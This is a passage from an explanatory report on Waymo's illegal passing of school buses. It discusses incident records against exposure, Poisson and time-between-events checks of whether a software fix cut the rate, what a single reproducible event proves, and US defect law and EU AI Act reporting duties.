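| 18 November 2025 to 14 January 2026 | Fixed release | 6 |
| 15 January to 25 March 2026 | Fixed release or a later one | 1 |

The first violation after the fix was on 1 December. The bus had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to a district official quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists four more, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety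 Board (NTSB), mentions another on 14 January. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports the one on 25 March.

Waymo had believed that its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But by February, co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana was saying that the patch was not a total fix, because each situation involving a bus is different, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026).

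In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a recall had stopped their school-bus violations. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it knew about happened after Waymo finished installing the fix (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). The total number of incidents is confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). The NTSB began its own investigation in January 2026 and has not published its final report, which Koopman expected 12 to 24 months after that start (*NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

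### Incident counts and exposure

An incident record contains only the failures that somebody noticed, whereas a test has a known number of trials and shows the evaluator the passes too. Austin detects violations unusually well because the school district put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Software flags possible violations, the camera company's staff filter the videos, and the police decide which ones deserve a citation. A city without cameras might record no violations even if Waymo's vehicles behaved the same way there.

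Citations also miss some events. Waymo found the first event it traced to the fault, on 22 September 2025, through its own monitoring, and nobody issued a citation for it. The lack of citations since March is encouraging but doesn't prove that the violations stopped. The number of citations, like the number of complaints about Claude, depends on how likely people are to report a failure.

Tests, by contrast, may be too small to catch a rare failure. In early December, the Austin district lent Waymo seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two vehicles for a four-hour test. If the vehicles met a stopped bus 100 times that day and the true failure rate was one in 2,000, the test would have had a 95% chance of finding no failures. School Transportation News quotes a district official as saying that two or three more violations followed.

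To turn incidents into a rate, an evaluator has to divide them by exposure, the number of opportunities for the error, which here means encounters with a stopped school bus. The most readily available figure is mileage. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), from the regulator NHTSA, put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. Miles are a reasonable denominator for crashes, which can happen almost anywhere. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurers' research body, used miles and found 68% fewer crashes per mile than for human drivers. Miles are a poor denominator for school bus errors, because in July, when most schools are closed, Waymo's vehicles could drive eight million miles and meet hardly any school buses.

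The number of vehicles has the same weakness and has also changed. NHTSA estimated 2,000 in October 2025, and the fleet had 4,488 by late November 2026, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The only public figure for encounters is vague. Waymo said in January 2026 that its software handles "thousands of school bus encounters weekly across the United States", as Carrier Management (2026) reports. Dividing Austin's 1.5 violations a week by, say, 3,000 encounters would give one violation per 2,000 encounters, but this would compare one city's violations with encounters nationwide. If most of the encounters were outside Austin, the true rate there must have been higher.

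Comparisons with human drivers also depend on how often each encounters a stopped school bus. By mid-January, Austin had issued more than 7,000 citations to all drivers for passing school buses, and 24 of these, or 0.3%, went to Waymo. If Waymo's vehicles accounted for 0.1% of all encounters with stopped buses, they were over three times as likely as other vehicles to pass illegally. If they accounted for 1%, they were about a third as likely. An Austin police official said that about 98% of the people cited did not get a second citation. Comparing Waymo with those people sets a whole fleet against individuals, who each encounter far fewer buses. But the fleet runs on the same software, so one citation should prevent repeat violations at least as well as it does for a person.

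In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for the missing data, including how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus and which software version was running in each incident. With both, NHTSA could calculate each version's failure rate per encounter, although neither is public.

### Checking whether the rate fell

Evaluators often compare counts of rare events using the Poisson distribution. If events occur independently at a steady rate, and μ is the number expected in a period, the probability of exactly k events is:

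P(k) = μᵏe^(−μ) / k!

Take an invented fleet that has 12 events in the 60 days before a fix and 3 in the 20 days after it. The count has fallen by three quarters, which a company might present as a success. But the second period is only a third as long, so with no improvement the evaluator would expect 4 events. The chance of 3 or fewer is:

e^(−4) × (1 + 4 + 4²/2 + 4³/6) = 43%

An unchanged fleet would therefore do this well almost half the time. A run of days without events would be stronger evidence. At the old rate of 0.2 a day, the chance of no events in t days is e^(−0.2t), which falls to 5% after 15 days. Allowing for uncertainty in the earlier rate raises this to about 17 days, since the same rate could easily have produced 9 or 15 events instead of 12.

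Partial improvements take much longer to confirm. The table assumes the old rate is known and allows a 5% risk of wrongly concluding that the rate has fallen.

| Days after the fix | Events expected without improvement | Most events that would still show a fall | Chance of showing it if the rate halved | Chance if it fell by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3 | 0 | 22% | 74% |
| 50 | 10 | 4 | 44% | over 99% |
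| 100 | 20 | 12 | 79% | over 99% |

The real Austin figures show how much exposure can affect the answer. The district recorded 14 violations in the 11 weeks before the fix, and there were six in the eight weeks after it. If the rate had not changed, about ten would be expected in those eight weeks, and six or fewer would occur about 11% of the time, which is weak evidence of an improvement. But schools probably closed for about three of those weeks, for Thanksgiving and Christmas. Excluding the closures lowers the expected number to 6.7, and six or fewer would then occur about half the time. The record up to mid-January therefore gives almost no sign that the fix reduced the rate. If more Waymo vehicles were driving in Austin by then, the rate per encounter may still have fallen.

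The five violations between 5 and 14 November are harder to interpret. The district's lawyers cited them as evidence that the update was not working, but Waymo was still installing it and the vehicles involved may not have had it yet. Waymo knows which version each vehicle was running, so these violations could have provided a useful comparison between vehicles with and without the update. If half the encounters in those days involved updated vehicles and the update made no difference, there would be only a one in 32 chance that all five violations involved vehicles without it. Even one violation by an updated vehicle would show that the fix was incomplete.

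NHTSA's finding that most incidents came after the fix doesn't show that the rate stayed the same either, because the period after the fix was longer. The faulty release was in use for about 13 weeks, and about 35 school weeks passed between when Waymo finished installing the fix and when NHTSA opened its recall query. If incidents fell from one a week to 0.4 a week, there would still be 13 before the fix and 14 after it. The finding does suggest that the public record is incomplete. If NHTSA's count includes all 19 of Austin's early violations, it must also include at least 20 later incidents, but only seven later ones in Austin are publicly known. The rest may have happened in other cities or come from Waymo's own records.

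### Charting the time between events

A p-chart doesn't work well for events this rare. A daily chart would show zero on most days, and without the number of encounters it would have no denominator. Quality engineers instead plot the time between one event and the next. If events occur at a steady rate, the gaps follow an exponential distribution, in which short gaps are common and very long ones rare. The chance that a gap exceeds t is e^(−t/m), where m is the mean gap. An upper limit as strict as the three-sigma limit on an ordinary chart is:

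upper limit = m × ln(1 / 0.00135) = 6.6m

The invented fleet averages 5 days between events, so a gap of more than 33 days signals that the rate has fallen. Charting single gaps is much worse for detecting an increase, because the matching lower limit is about ten minutes. To detect an increase, the evaluator can chart the time taken by four events, which averages 20 days. Four events in less than about 2.3 days would signal that the rate has risen.

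Before the fix, the mean gap between violations in Austin was about 5.6 days, which puts the upper limit at 37 days. The 24-day gap from 19 December to 12 January is within that limit. The next long gap, from 14 January to 25 March, lasted 70 days, far longer than a short school holiday could explain. If the public record is complete for those weeks, the rate in Austin fell sharply after mid-January, two months after Waymo installed the fix. A later software release or fewer Waymo trips near schools could explain the drop. But local reporters may have stopped covering every new violation, and NHTSA's confidential count is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

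Waymo could avoid the problem of school holidays by counting encounters between violations instead of days. With one violation in every 2,000 encounters, the upper limit would be about 13,200 encounters without a violation. A fleet with 3,000 encounters a week and no violations would pass that limit in about a month of term, and the summer holiday would add nothing to the count. The chart would still assume that violations are independent. If a vehicle illegally passes the same bus at the same awkward junction on three mornings, the evaluator should probably count the three violations as one event.

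### When one event is enough

NHTSA opened its first investigation in October 2025 based on one media report, about a Waymo vehicle in Atlanta that had driven around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. The regulator judged that other such incidents had very probably happened, given how many miles the fleet was driving, and the Austin record showed that they had.

One event can reveal more about Waymo's fleet than about human drivers or metal parts, because Waymo's vehicles run the same software. A broken bolt may be the only bad one in its batch, and one driver passing a stopped school bus is no evidence about the next driver. If engineers can replay the sensor recordings from one event, reproduce the software's error, and eliminate it by changing one component, they have shown that any vehicle with that release would make the same mistake in the same situation. Waymo told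 NHTSA that 100% of the 3,067 recalled vehicles had the defect, although it linked only 12 citations to it.

Evaluators can sometimes prove a fault in a language model's software the same way. For example, a unit test could have proved Claude's 2025 compiler fault. Proving a fault in the model itself is harder, because the model may not repeat a mistake when someone reruns the prompt.

There is a good objection to relying on a single event, which is that an error can be perfectly reproducible and still too rare to matter. The number of events to expect is:

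encounters × share with the triggering conditions × chance of the error under those conditions

Suppose the error always happens when the conditions occur. With 3,000 encounters a week, conditions that arise in one encounter in 2,000 will produce 1.5 violations a week, while conditions that arise in one in ten million will produce a violation about once every 64 years. Replaying an event shows only how likely the error is once the conditions occur. Engineers still need data from the road to estimate how often the conditions arise, and that estimate may go out of date when the fleet enters a new city. In Waymo's case the objection is weak, because violations were already happening about every five days in Austin.

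Knowing one mechanism also doesn't show that it caused every event. Waymo connected its 12 citations to the faulty release, and they all date from 25 September to 14 November, so at least seven of Austin's 19 violations were not among them. Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, three months before the release, though the later Claims Journal report gives only six. Some of these violations may have had causes that the November fix did not address.

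In at least one later event, the immediate cause was different. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo vehicle stopped correctly for a bus in Austin and sent a prompt to a remote assistant in Michigan to check whether it was "a school bus with active signals", according to the NTSB. The assistant answered no, and the vehicle drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

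As with the invented court cases, whether the error recurred after the fix depends on how it is described. It clearly recurred if the description is "passes a stopped school bus", but it may not have if the description is "drives on because the software calculates that the vehicle is in the bus's way". Only the first description matters for children crossing the road, though the second shows engineers what to repair. An evaluator could treat the assistant's wrong answer as a one-off human error, but every vehicle that follows such an answer while a stop arm is visibly extended has the same weakness. People will sometimes answer wrongly, so if Waymo's system doesn't check their answers, the resulting violations are common-cause variation.

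Rivers reports that the first of Waymo's two recalls of 30 November 2026 covered vehicles that entered closed freeway lanes, and the second covered vehicles that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The second error resembles driving on too early at a school bus, but the resemblance is not evidence that the two errors have the same cause. Replaying both kinds of event in the same software release would show whether one component produced them.

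To check a fix properly, Waymo would have to replay the recorded events that led to the recall, along with variations in distance, lighting and bus design, and see whether the mechanism that caused them is gone. It would also have to count all illegal passes per encounter with a stopped school bus, whatever their cause, to see whether the buses are safer, because vehicles could still pass them illegally for other reasons.

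### What the law counts as a defect

US law requires manufacturers to recall vehicles with a safety-related defect, but it sets no failure rate above which a problem counts as a defect. The leading test comes from *United States v. General Motors*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1975. Wheels had broken on some of GM's pickup trucks, and the company blamed owners for overloading them. The court held that a part is defective if it has a "significant number of failures" in normal operation, including failures caused by misuse the manufacturer could reasonably foresee.

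A number of failures is "significant" in this test if it is more than trivial, even if it is not statistically significant. Whether it is trivial depends on the failure rate, the rate for comparable parts and how important the part is to safety. A few failures may be enough for a steering system but would not be for a radio. The court also held that the government can prove a defect from the record of failures alone, without identifying the engineering cause. The government must separately show that the defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety.

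This test resembles a specification limit more than a control limit. In the invented example, the three events after the fix don't show whether the rate fell, but a regulator could still decide that three in 20 days are too many. NHTSA could meet the test with the number of illegal passes, or with a mechanism that every vehicle shares plus evidence that the triggering conditions occur in ordinary driving. Waymo's recall was voluntary, so no court had to decide whether its school-bus violations met the test. NHTSA now has to judge whether the remedy was adequate, and can seek a new or wider recall if it wasn't.

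Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime, even before anyone has identified a defect. Article 73 requires them to report even a single serious incident once they establish that the system caused it, or that this is reasonably likely, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The deadline is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. But the Act defines a serious incident by outcomes such as death, serious injury and serious damage to property, so an illegal pass that hurts nobody would probably not qualify and would appear only in the monitoring data.

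The Act largely leaves cars to the EU's separate vehicle-approval rules, so these two articles would not directly govern a company like Waymo. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for other high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Since 2 August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. The European Commission has had the power to enforce that duty since 2 August 2026.
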